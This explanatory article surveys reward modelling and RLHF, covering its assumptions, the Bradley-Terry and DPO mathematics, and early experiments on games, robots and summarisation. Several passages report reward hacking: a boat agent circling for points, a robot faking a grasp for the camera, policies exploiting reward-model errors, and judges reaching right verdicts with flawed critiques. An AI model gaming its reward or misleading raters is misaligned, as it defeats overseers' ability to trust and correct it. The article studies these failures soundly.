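# Reward modelling as an alignment technique: what it assumes about human judgement and how reliable it has proved

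## What is reward modelling, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Reward modelling is a method for training an AI system to do things that people can recognise as good but cannot easily define. Human raters compare or score examples of the system's behaviour. A reward model learns from their judgements to give any behaviour a numerical score, which should be high when a person would approve. Training then adjusts the AI system so that its behaviour earns high scores. When this training uses reinforcement learning, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). By 2023, RLHF had become the central method for adapting leading language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to what people want from them (Casper, Davies et al., *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023).

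### Reinforcement learning and the trouble with hand-written rewards

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. An agent, such as a game-playing program or a simulated robot, repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. It receives rewards, which are numbers that indicate how well it is doing. ACM (2025), the computing society that gave Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton the Turing Award for laying the field's foundations, noted that animal trainers have used the same idea for thousands of years.

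The agent chooses actions using its policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given everything the agent has seen and done so far. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model itself. The reward function turns what happens into a number. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, training typically searches for a policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This sum does not include anything the designers want but have left out of the reward function.

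Games come with a score, but for most other tasks somebody has to write the reward function by hand. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the points would reflect racing performance well enough and trained the agent on them. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without having to finish the course.

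The learning algorithm worked correctly, and the agent did very well at what the reward function measured. The researchers had wrongly assumed that scoring points would mean racing well. Rewarding progress along the track looks like an easy fix, but only because anyone watching can see the fault and the track is simple to describe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward for such a task has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how anyone would define "clean" in those terms.

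OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) illustrates the alternative with a backflip. Researchers spent two hours writing a reward function to make a simulated robot flip backwards. The function multiplied a measure of backward roll by one plus the sum of 0.3 times the robot's height, 0.1 times a term built from its movements and sensor readings, and 0.05 times its backward slide. That robot did flip, but the researchers thought the flip was much more elegant when another robot learned from a person who watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. This took about 900 judgements and less than an hour of the person's time, and the person did not have to decide how much weight to give height relative to slide. The backflip is only one task, chosen by the people who invented the method, so it is better as an illustration than as a measure of the method's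 benefit.

### Learning what to achieve, and leaving the how to the machine

Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, turned this approach into a general proposal in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They addressed what they called the agent alignment problem, which is how to create agents that behave as their users intend. They split the problem in two: a reward model learns what to achieve from the user's feedback, and the agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning.

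The reward model and the agent's policy learn at the same time. The agent acts, the user judges samples of its behaviour, and the reward model adjusts to fit those judgements. Meanwhile, the policy adjusts to get more reward from the current reward model. This produces new behaviour for the user to judge. Leike and colleagues left the form of the feedback open, so it could consist of scores, demonstrations or examples of the desired end state. Comparisons, in which a rater says which of two responses is better, became the standard form for language models.

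The main advantage Leike and colleagues saw in reward modelling is that the user only has to evaluate outcomes. When a program wins a game of Go, it is often very hard to work out which moves won it, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. Some older methods leave this to the human trainer, who must approve or disapprove of individual actions or show the agent how to do the task. With reward modelling, the trainer can judge the result and leave the agent to discover which actions led to it. An agent trained this way may also find a method nobody would have taught it, whereas a perfect imitator does only as well as the person it copies. Leike and colleagues had in mind AlphaGo's Move 37, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in the program's favour.

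Reward modelling also saves labour. Reinforcement learning can take weeks of play to master an Atari game, and no one could judge all of it. The reward model scores most of the play instead; in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. Because the objective is separate from the policy, developers can also keep the reward model and switch to a better learning algorithm when one becomes available.

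Leike and colleagues also emphasised that separating the reward model from the policy lets developers check each independently. If developers understand the reward function, they know what the agent is optimising for. But a reward model can be hard to understand, because it is usually a neural network and about as opaque as any other. Developers can still test how well its scores agree with human judgements that were not used to train it. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that even a correct reward model would not guarantee good behaviour, because the policy may fail to learn what the rewards encourage, a shortfall they called the reward-result gap.

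"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" expresses the hope that the method would be a "one-stop solution" for many safety problems, including agents that resist being switched off, cause needless side effects or cheat when unsupervised. It supports this with a short existence proof. Consider the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as intended. If the set is not empty, some reward function produces that behaviour, namely one that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to the set. The proof is valid, but it shows only that a suitable reward function exists. As the paper acknowledges, it leaves open whether any reward model could represent that function or learn it from a practical amount of feedback.

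### The two assumptions

Leike and colleagues stated the proposal's assumptions explicitly, including that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." They argued that most people manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning has done well with other concepts that are hard to define. For example, nobody can write down what distinguishes a cat from a dog in a picture, but a network can learn the difference from enough labelled photographs. Some intentions may have no crisp definition, in which case learning them is the only option. They conceded that such networks fail on inputs crafted to fool them and on inputs unlike their training data, but thought these failures, though relevant, did not contradict the assumption.

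The comparison with cats is imperfect, because people who label photographs mostly agree and their labels are what the network has to learn. A rater's judgement of a piece of behaviour is only evidence about an intention, and the rater may be hurried, mistaken or unsure. A network could therefore predict such judgements very well without learning the intention.

The other assumption is that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior", where easier may mean needing less labour or fewer insights. For example, they note that writing an excellent research paper takes expertise and hard work, while reviewers assess papers routinely. They also draw an analogy with computer science. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but a proposed trip can be checked quickly. Most computer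 scientists believe that no fast method exists for a large class of such problems (the conjecture that P is not equal to NP). The analogy lends the assumption some support, but human judges can make mistakes, unlike the mathematical check.

Leike and colleagues noted an exception to the assumption that evaluating is easier than doing. When a task allows only a few possible outcomes, as with a yes-or-no question, evaluating an answer may be no easier than finding it, because the user may have to work out the answer to know whether "yes" is right. They argued that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because judging an explanation is typically easier than producing one.

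Asking for explanations seems to help most where careful inspection can expose a bad one, as it can expose a flawed step in a mathematical proof. It helps less where a false account can be as fluent as a true one. Casper and colleagues later listed the fact that people can be misled among the fundamental limitations of RLHF, because the reward model learns from approval and a policy can therefore exploit the difference between what is good and what people evaluate positively. Explanations give the rater more information, but they also give the policy more opportunity to persuade. Leike and colleagues accepted that unaided people cannot evaluate some outcomes, such as machine code or the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem, and proposed that AI assistants trained on simpler tasks should help with the judging.

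### What the proposal leaves out

Leike and colleagues set aside the questions of whose preferences the agent should follow, how it should trade one user's preferences off against another's, and when it should disobey, which they called the preference payload. They considered a single agent serving a single user, and held that the method is neutral between ethical views and between legal or social frameworks, provided it gets enough feedback. This is a reasonable way to isolate a technical problem, but it is harder to maintain outside the laboratory, because a developer who trains one reward model on many raters' comparisons has combined their preferences in some way, whether or not anyone thought about how.

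They also wrote that they had no finished plan and that success was not guaranteed. They set out research questions whose answers would show whether reward modelling can scale to harder tasks. Evidence that it fails in some domain therefore does not refute their claims, though it does count against the hope that one method would solve the whole family of safety problems.

### Where the idea came from

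The idea that choices reveal values is much older than machine learning. Economists call it revealed preference theory, and Casper and colleagues traced RLHF back to it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also traced the method to philosophy and optimal control. An important step in computer science came in 2000, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to recover a reward function by watching someone who already behaves optimally. Behaviour alone cannot identify the reward function, because many reward functions fit the same actions, including one that assigns zero to everything. The approach also needs a demonstrator who can do the task.

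Sometimes nobody can demonstrate the desired behaviour. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, were interested in swarms of robots, where an expert may know what the swarm should do without being able to demonstrate it or say what any individual robot should be rewarded for. The expert can still rank behaviours, so in their method the agent shows a new one, the expert compares it with the best so far, and the agent updates its estimate of what the expert likes. A couple of dozen rankings were enough for a competent policy on two small test problems, one of them a simulation of cancer treatment.

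Christiano and colleagues applied the same basic approach to much harder tasks, Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of moving parts, and replaced hand-picked features with deep neural networks. They asked people to compare clips one or two seconds long instead of whole performances, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work for less than ten times the human effort. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz et al., 2018) then combined comparisons with demonstrations, and Leike and colleagues drew on both sets of experiments for their proposal later that year.

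Reward modelling was later applied to language models, where reward models trained on human judgements are now one source of reward among several. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argued in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that reward models, AI judges and programmed checks, such as unit tests for code, are all imperfect stand-ins for what developers want. On that view, the CoastRunners problem persists with a learned reward, because a model can still score well without doing what its developers intended.

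### Three separate questions about reliability

Wang and colleagues use the term "proxy gap" for the difference between what developers want and what the reward measures. For a reward model, it helps to split this gap into two parts. Let w be how good a response really is by the standards of the people concerned, j how favourably raters judge it, and s the score the reward model gives it. If we pretend that all three are numbers on one scale, then w − s = (w − j) + (j − s). Either part can be large while the other is small, and they need different remedies.

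Human judgements (j) can differ from what people want (w), and w − j represents this difference. In one of OpenAI's early experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the person watching to be holding the object. A reward model that predicted this person's approval perfectly would have rewarded this behaviour.

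A reward model may fail to learn the raters' judgements, leaving a gap, j − s, between those judgements and the model's scores. More careful raters will not close this gap if the model has too little data or picks up the wrong pattern. In the Atari results that Leike and colleagues reproduced from Ibarz and colleagues, the learned reward followed the true score closely in Beamrider and Q*bert but poorly in Breakout and Private Eye.

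A reward model may be accurate on the responses that raters saw and wrong about others, and training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, errors included. What counts as "sufficiently" accurate therefore depends on how strongly the policy is optimised against the reward model, which neither of the two assumptions addresses directly. Leike and colleagues thought that exploitation of the reward model's errors was possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. They already had an example from the Atari work, in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's predicted reward went up while its actual game score plummeted.

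## How is a reward model trained on human comparisons, and how is it used?

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the method that most later work on language models starts from. They used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers produced a starting policy by training GPT-3 to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). The contractors then ranked the models' responses, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the policy to write responses that the reward model scored highly. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000 and reinforcement learning 31,000. The reinforcement learning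 needed no further human labels.

Developers can repeat the ranking and the reinforcement learning in a loop like the one Leike and colleagues proposed, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons compared outputs from policies fine-tuned only with supervised learning.

### Collecting the comparisons

A language model picks each word partly at random, so one prompt can produce many different responses. Developers sample two or more of them and ask a rater to compare them. The InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which is quicker than judging pairs one by one. A ranking of k responses gives a preference for every possible pair, or k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so four responses yield six comparisons and nine yield 36.

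Those 36 comparisons provide less information than 36 separate judgements, because they all come from one person's ranking of nine texts and cannot contradict one another. This became a problem when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset. Each response appeared in up to eight pairs, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, learning peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. They solved the problem by training on all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging over them, which also saved computing because the model had to process each response only once.

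Projects differ in how they treat comparisons with no clear winner. Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, and discarded pairs that people felt unable to compare. They also trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which those models disagreed most, hoping these would be more informative, but in some tasks this made the results worse. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) had more success at choosing pairs in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*. They found that pairing responses at random wastes effort when the labelling budget is small. Their best method combined the Swiss system from chess tournaments with a rule that favours the pairings likely to be most informative.

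### From comparisons to scores

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. The last layer of a language model turns its internal representation of the text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers replace that layer with one that produces a single number, the score. The rest of the network keeps what it learned from large amounts of text, so it only has to learn from the comparisons which features of a response go with raters' approval. The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numerical weights) even when the policy had 175 billion, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of reward model sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

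The new layer's output means nothing until training ties it to what raters chose, and for that developers need a choice model. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a statistics paper of 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A to a given prompt. The model then sets

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being the rater's choice. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 1 and A's chance is 73 per cent. A gap of 2 gives 88 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95. Christiano and colleagues compared this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other. The formula is an assumption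 about how people choose, and fitting the scores does not test it.

Fitting means adjusting the network so that the choices raters actually made become as probable as possible under the formula. For each comparison the training program computes a loss,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

using the natural logarithm, and then changes the weights slightly to lower the average. Suppose again that A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. The size of the correction depends on how surprising the choice was. The pressure on the gap between the two scores is proportional to the probability that the model had given to the other outcome, which is 0.27 when the rater agrees with the model and 0.73 when the rater disagrees.

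The loss also makes the scores reflect how often people agree. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is about 1. If all 100 prefer A, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets. Christiano and colleagues limited this by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, so that the predicted probability could never exceed 95 per cent. With language models, the usual safeguard is to stop training early. Lambert reports in the *Reward Modeling* chapter of his textbook that most developers make only one pass through the data.

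### Why the zero point is arbitrary

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to scores of 1.2 and 0.2 changes neither the predicted outcome nor the loss, so no amount of comparison data can show whether a constant has been added. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, since raters only compare responses to the same prompt. The unit is fixed, however, because doubling every gap would change the 73 per cent prediction to 88 per cent, and the data can show which is more accurate.

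A score on its own is therefore weak evidence of a response's quality. A rater who prefers a poor response to a terrible one produces the same kind of data as a rater who prefers an excellent response to a good one. Developers who want a reference point have to add it themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0. A reward model that Nvidia released in 2024 gave scores between −33.50 and 2.654 on a standard set of test responses, but that range doesn't show what score an acceptable response would get.

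### Optimising a policy against the scores

In the reinforcement learning step, the policy receives a prompt and writes a complete response, and the reward model scores it. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes responses that score better than expected more likely and limits how far the policy moves in one update. They did not have it maximise the score alone. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π₀ for the starting policy. The usual aim is to maximise

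average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence here is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over responses sampled from the new policy. It is zero if the policy has not changed and grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that were once unlikely. The coefficient β sets how heavily the policy is penalised for moving away from the starting policy. Developers use this penalty because the reward model was trained on responses much like the starting policy's, so its scores for very different text are unreliable. The penalty also helps keep the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. Experiments are needed to determine how well it protects against errors in the reward model.

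This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took from earlier work:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Rearranging the objective for a single prompt into β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*) shows why π* is the best policy. The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*.

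The best policy reweights each response in the starting policy by exp(r/β). For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, equally likely at the start, with scores of 1 and 0. If β is 0.5, the better response gets a weight of exp(2), about 7.4, and the other gets a weight of 1. The best policy therefore gives the better response 7.4/8.4, or about 88 per cent, of the time. Its average score is 0.88 and its penalty is 0.16, for a net value of 0.72. A policy that always gave the better response would have an average score of 1 but a penalty of 0.35, for a net value of 0.65. The unchanged starting policy would have a net value of 0.50.

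The better response would come up 62 per cent of the time with β at 2, 73 per cent with β at 1, and practically always with β at 0.1. The Bradley-Terry model also predicts that 73 per cent of raters would prefer it. The starting probabilities matter just as much. If the starting policy gave the better response 1 per cent of the time, training with β at 0.5 would raise that only to about 7 per cent. This is one reason to begin with supervised fine-tuning, which makes good responses reasonably likely before training against the reward model begins.

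Nobody can compute the solution directly for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Reinforcement learning searches for it by trial and error, and may fall short. Ouyang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning could weaken some of the model's other abilities, but that mixing in further training on ordinary text largely preserved them.

### Choosing the best of several responses

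Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-n, they draw n responses to a prompt from the starting policy, score them and keep the one with the highest score. If the policy is equally likely to give either of two responses, best-of-n misses the better one only when all n draws produce the other, so the chance of getting it is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. That is 75 per cent for two draws and 87.5 per cent for three. The result for three draws is about the same as training with β at 0.5 in the example above. Best-of-n needs no reinforcement learning, but the system has to write n responses to every prompt, whereas a trained policy writes one.

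Best-of-n also shifts the distribution of responses, so researchers measure its strength with the same KL divergence. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) compares methods by how much reward they gain for a given divergence. Many papers calculate the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula is not always exact. In the example with two responses, the true value cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

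### Training without a separate reward model

The exact solution led Rafailov and colleagues to a shortcut they called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the score in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

So if a policy is the best one for some reward function, the reward function can be read off from how the policy differs from the starting policy, apart from the term with Z(x). That term is the one nobody can compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels:

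P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log[π*(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − β log[π*(B|x)/π₀(B|x)]).

The last step is to replace π* with the policy being trained and minimise the same loss as before on the raters' comparisons. This trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The algebra agrees with the earlier example, where the policy moved from 50 per cent for each response to 88 and 12 per cent. The logarithms of the two ratios are 0.57 and −1.43, which differ by 2. Multiplying that difference by β = 0.5 gives the same score gap of 1 and the same 73 per cent prediction.

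Each update makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The update is larger when the language model's implied scores rank the rejected response higher. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry model of how people choose, so any fault in that model also affects DPO. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a policy can represent the preferences of any reward function consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, so removing the separate reward model does not, in principle, limit which of these preferences DPO can represent.

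In practice the two routes differ mainly in the data they use. A separate reward model can score new responses that the policy writes during training, including kinds of response that no rater has seen, while ordinary DPO learns only from a fixed set of pairs. DPO also applies the KL penalty differently. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that it satisfies the KL constraint at its final solution but does not enforce it during training, which makes overfitting easier. Unanimous comparisons are a particular problem because DPO uses the same loss as reward-model training, which keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implied scores widens.

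Their survey covers methods that each change part of DPO. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever wider one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) replaces comparisons with labels of good or bad, and borrows from psychology the idea that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the starting policy as a reference and divides a response's log-probability by its length, which is meant to reduce the advantage of long answers.

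### Ratings instead of comparisons

Raters can also mark each response separately, say from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. The reward model then learns by regression: training minimises the squared difference between its score and the rater's mark. It was hard to tell whether marks or comparisons worked better, because each needs data in its own format and no public dataset had both for the same responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia set out to provide such a dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

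Their raters scored two responses to each prompt, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair. They dropped the 10 per cent of pairs where even those three differed widely and another 22 per cent where the average rounded to no preference, which left 7,118 pairs.

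The marks and the comparisons mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in marks. But when two responses received the same mark for helpfulness, raters still consistently preferred one in 45.5 per cent of cases. Comparisons can evidently pick up differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to record. Only marks, however, show whether a response was any good.

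Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model rates the better response higher, averaged over four categories.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness marks | 93.0 |
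| Bradley-Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, requiring a wider gap for stronger preferences | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, giving stronger preferences more weight | 92.7 |
| Weighted Bradley-Terry, starting from the regression model | 93.7 |
| The same, with its changes to the weights extrapolated | 94.1 |

The two Bradley-Terry variants in the middle use the strength of preference in different ways. Let m be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". One variant subtracts m from the score gap inside the loss, so the loss on a "much better" pair becomes small only when the gap is well above 3. Meta used a loss of this kind for its Llama 2 models and, according to Lambert, removed it for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk. The weighted variant multiplies the ordinary loss by m, which has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair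 three times and a "slightly better" pair once.

The best regression model and the best plain Bradley-Terry model differ by only 0.3 points, which is too little to prefer either on the basis of one benchmark. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues concluded that the format matters less than using all the information the raters gave, and the combined model's higher score fits that view. But regression scores stay close to the 0-to-4 scale, so a developer can use them to discard every response below a chosen mark, whereas Bradley-Terry scores can only rank responses to the same prompt.

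The researchers then trained policies, again starting from the Llama model. On Arena Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo judges the responses, the Llama model scored 55.7 before this training. The best of three DPO versions scored 52.9, PPO with the combined reward model scored 58.6, and REINFORCE, an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 85.0. This is some evidence for keeping a separate reward model, but the comparison is not quite even, because the reward model was also trained on the helpfulness marks, while DPO used only the comparisons. The choice of algorithm also mattered more here than the presence of a reward model, since REINFORCE beat PPO by far more than PPO beat DPO.

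Developers can also produce scores in other ways. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with an ordinary classifier. The classifiers generally did better on two datasets, although another reward model supplied the correct answers in those tests. For long chains of reasoning, developers sometimes use process reward models. Lambert describes these as scoring every step instead of the whole response, so they need labels for every step.

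### Reward models that write out their judgement

A reward model with a single numerical output cannot explain its scores. A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary text output. Developers give it the user's prompt, two responses and instructions for judging them, and it answers with a label, A or B (*RRC*, 2026). The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the output can also be a written critique or the probability of a particular token, which gives a graded signal.

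The simplest version uses a language model as the judge and needs no training on comparisons. Lambert reproduces the instructions from one well-known benchmark, under which the judge must give a short explanation and then a verdict, ignoring the order and length of the responses. Order and length can still influence the verdict despite these instructions.

Training a reward model to explain its verdicts well has proved difficult. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also asked their raters to justify each preference in writing, and trained a model to write a justification before giving its verdict. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a model trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0. They warned that about 6,600 free-form examples might be too few to draw a firm conclusion. *GRAM-R²* (2025) reports that reasoning before the verdict significantly improves reward models, but that human-written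 reasons are expensive to collect.

Many developers therefore use reinforcement learning here as well. The generative reward model writes its own critique and verdict, and earns a reward if the verdict matches the human label. But a guess is right half the time, so the model can earn the reward with a flawed critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba, found that 20 to 30 per cent of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques even in strong models, and 44 per cent did in one 7-billion-parameter model. In one example, the prompt asks for the main causes of the French Revolution. The model picks the better response, but it praises that response's structure and calls both responses factually correct, whereas the human critique finds historical errors in the worse one.

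They used another language model to compare each critique with a human one, and counted the critique as flawed when its main points did not match. A sound critique that differed from the human one could therefore have counted as flawed, although the matching agreed with hand-made labels in about 92 per cent of 49 test cases. To remedy flawed critiques, they added a bonus for making the same main points as a person's critique. Both models they first tried this on became better judges than with the verdict reward alone.

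Generative reward models are also slow. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues estimate that an ordinary reward model needs about as much computing as generating one token, while a written comparison can take hundreds. Comparing responses in pairs requires even more computing during reinforcement learning, where the policy often writes a group of responses to each prompt. A group of 16 contains 120 pairs. *IRPM* (2026) trains a generative reward model on human comparisons but has it score each response separately, which reduces 120 judgements to 16.

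### Letting an AI do the comparing

Because human comparisons cost money, developers can have a language model compare the responses instead, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) traces the approach to Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022. In Constitutional AI, people write a set of principles, and a language model decides which of two responses fits them better. Lee and colleagues found in 2023 that policies trained on AI labels performed about as well as those trained on human labels. Developers can fit the reward model to the AI's comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss and leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

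*Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) shows the procedure in a small setting, where a system learns to control traffic. A person states the objectives once, in ordinary language, before training begins. A language model then analyses two stretches of the system's behaviour separately and outputs 1 or 2 to indicate the better one, or 0 if it is not confident. The method discards the pairs marked 0 and trains the reward model on the rest.

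Discarding uncertain pairs makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it may also lead the reward model to learn wider gaps in quality than the judges' opinions justify. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the model learns that two responses are close in quality when judges split over them. If those close cases are missing, it sees mostly clear preferences. Leaving ties out of HelpSteer2-Preference can have the same effect.

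AI judges can also be more sensitive than people to the order of the responses. Human raters for HelpSteer2-Preference chose the second response about 5 percentage points more often than the first. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues contrast this with earlier findings of position bias between 25 and 75 per cent when GPT-4 or Claude were the judges. Developers can reduce the effect by presenting each pair in both orders. The AI's other biases are harder to remove because a reward model trained on its labels learns to predict the AI's judgements. People's wishes then influence the policy only through the written principles and what the judging model had already learned about human preferences.

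## What gains have experiments with reward models shown?

Four experiments published between 2017 and 2022 showed gains from reward modelling, on tasks that progressed from video games to open-ended conversation. In the first, a program could compute how well the agent had done, but in the other three, success mostly meant that paid raters liked the results.

### Robots and games with a hidden score

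Christiano and colleagues chose eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had reward functions, which they hid from the agents. Contractors read one or two sentences about each task and then compared pairs of clips, usually taking three to five seconds per pair. For two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers made the comparisons instead. The researchers then used the hidden reward functions to measure how well the agents had learned, so the results did not depend on anyone's opinion. As a baseline, they trained other agents on the true reward. They also trained some on artificial comparisons that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward, to see how much human error affected performance.

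With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched the baseline on all the robot tasks. Human comparisons were usually 50% to 100% as effective as artificial ones. They were more effective than artificial ones on one task, with a four-legged robot, apparently because the raters were told to favour clips in which it stood upright. With 1,400 artificial comparisons, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success.

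The Atari games proved harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents improved on most games and matched or beat the baseline on some. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because clips of a second or two are confusing to watch. In the racing game Enduro, human comparisons worked better than the true reward because an agent rarely overtakes by trial and error, and the raters also favoured clips in which it was catching up. Each result with human raters comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

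The researchers also taught some behaviours that had no reward function. Besides the backflip, they used 800 comparisons to train a running robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to train a car in Enduro to keep level with the traffic. They made these comparisons themselves and judged the results by watching, so this is a weaker test than the tasks with a hidden score.

The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers collected them all at the start of training on Pong, the reward model learned only part of the game from the early clips. Agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

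### Summaries that beat the ones people wrote

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to a task with no hidden score. Their models had to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The baseline was supervised fine-tuning on the posters' own summaries. About 80 contractors made the 64,832 comparisons, according to OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*. Contractors also judged the outcome by comparing each model's summaries with the posters' own.

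The contractors preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with a reward model to the posters' own summaries 61 per cent of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times as large, which was trained to imitate the posters, 43 per cent of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with a reward model reached about 70 per cent. When the contractors marked summaries out of seven, this model got full marks 45 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the posters and 20 per cent for a supervised model of the same size.

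The gains carried over to news articles, which the reward model had not been trained on. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did almost as well on them as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, although its summaries were about half as long. But raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to the news summaries used for fine-tuning, so those were not a high standard.

Stiennon and colleagues also checked whether the reward model was a better target than ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE matched the raters' preferences about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50 per cent, no better than chance, on summaries from the policy trained with human feedback. The reward model still matched their preferences 62 per cent of the time on summaries from that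 policy.

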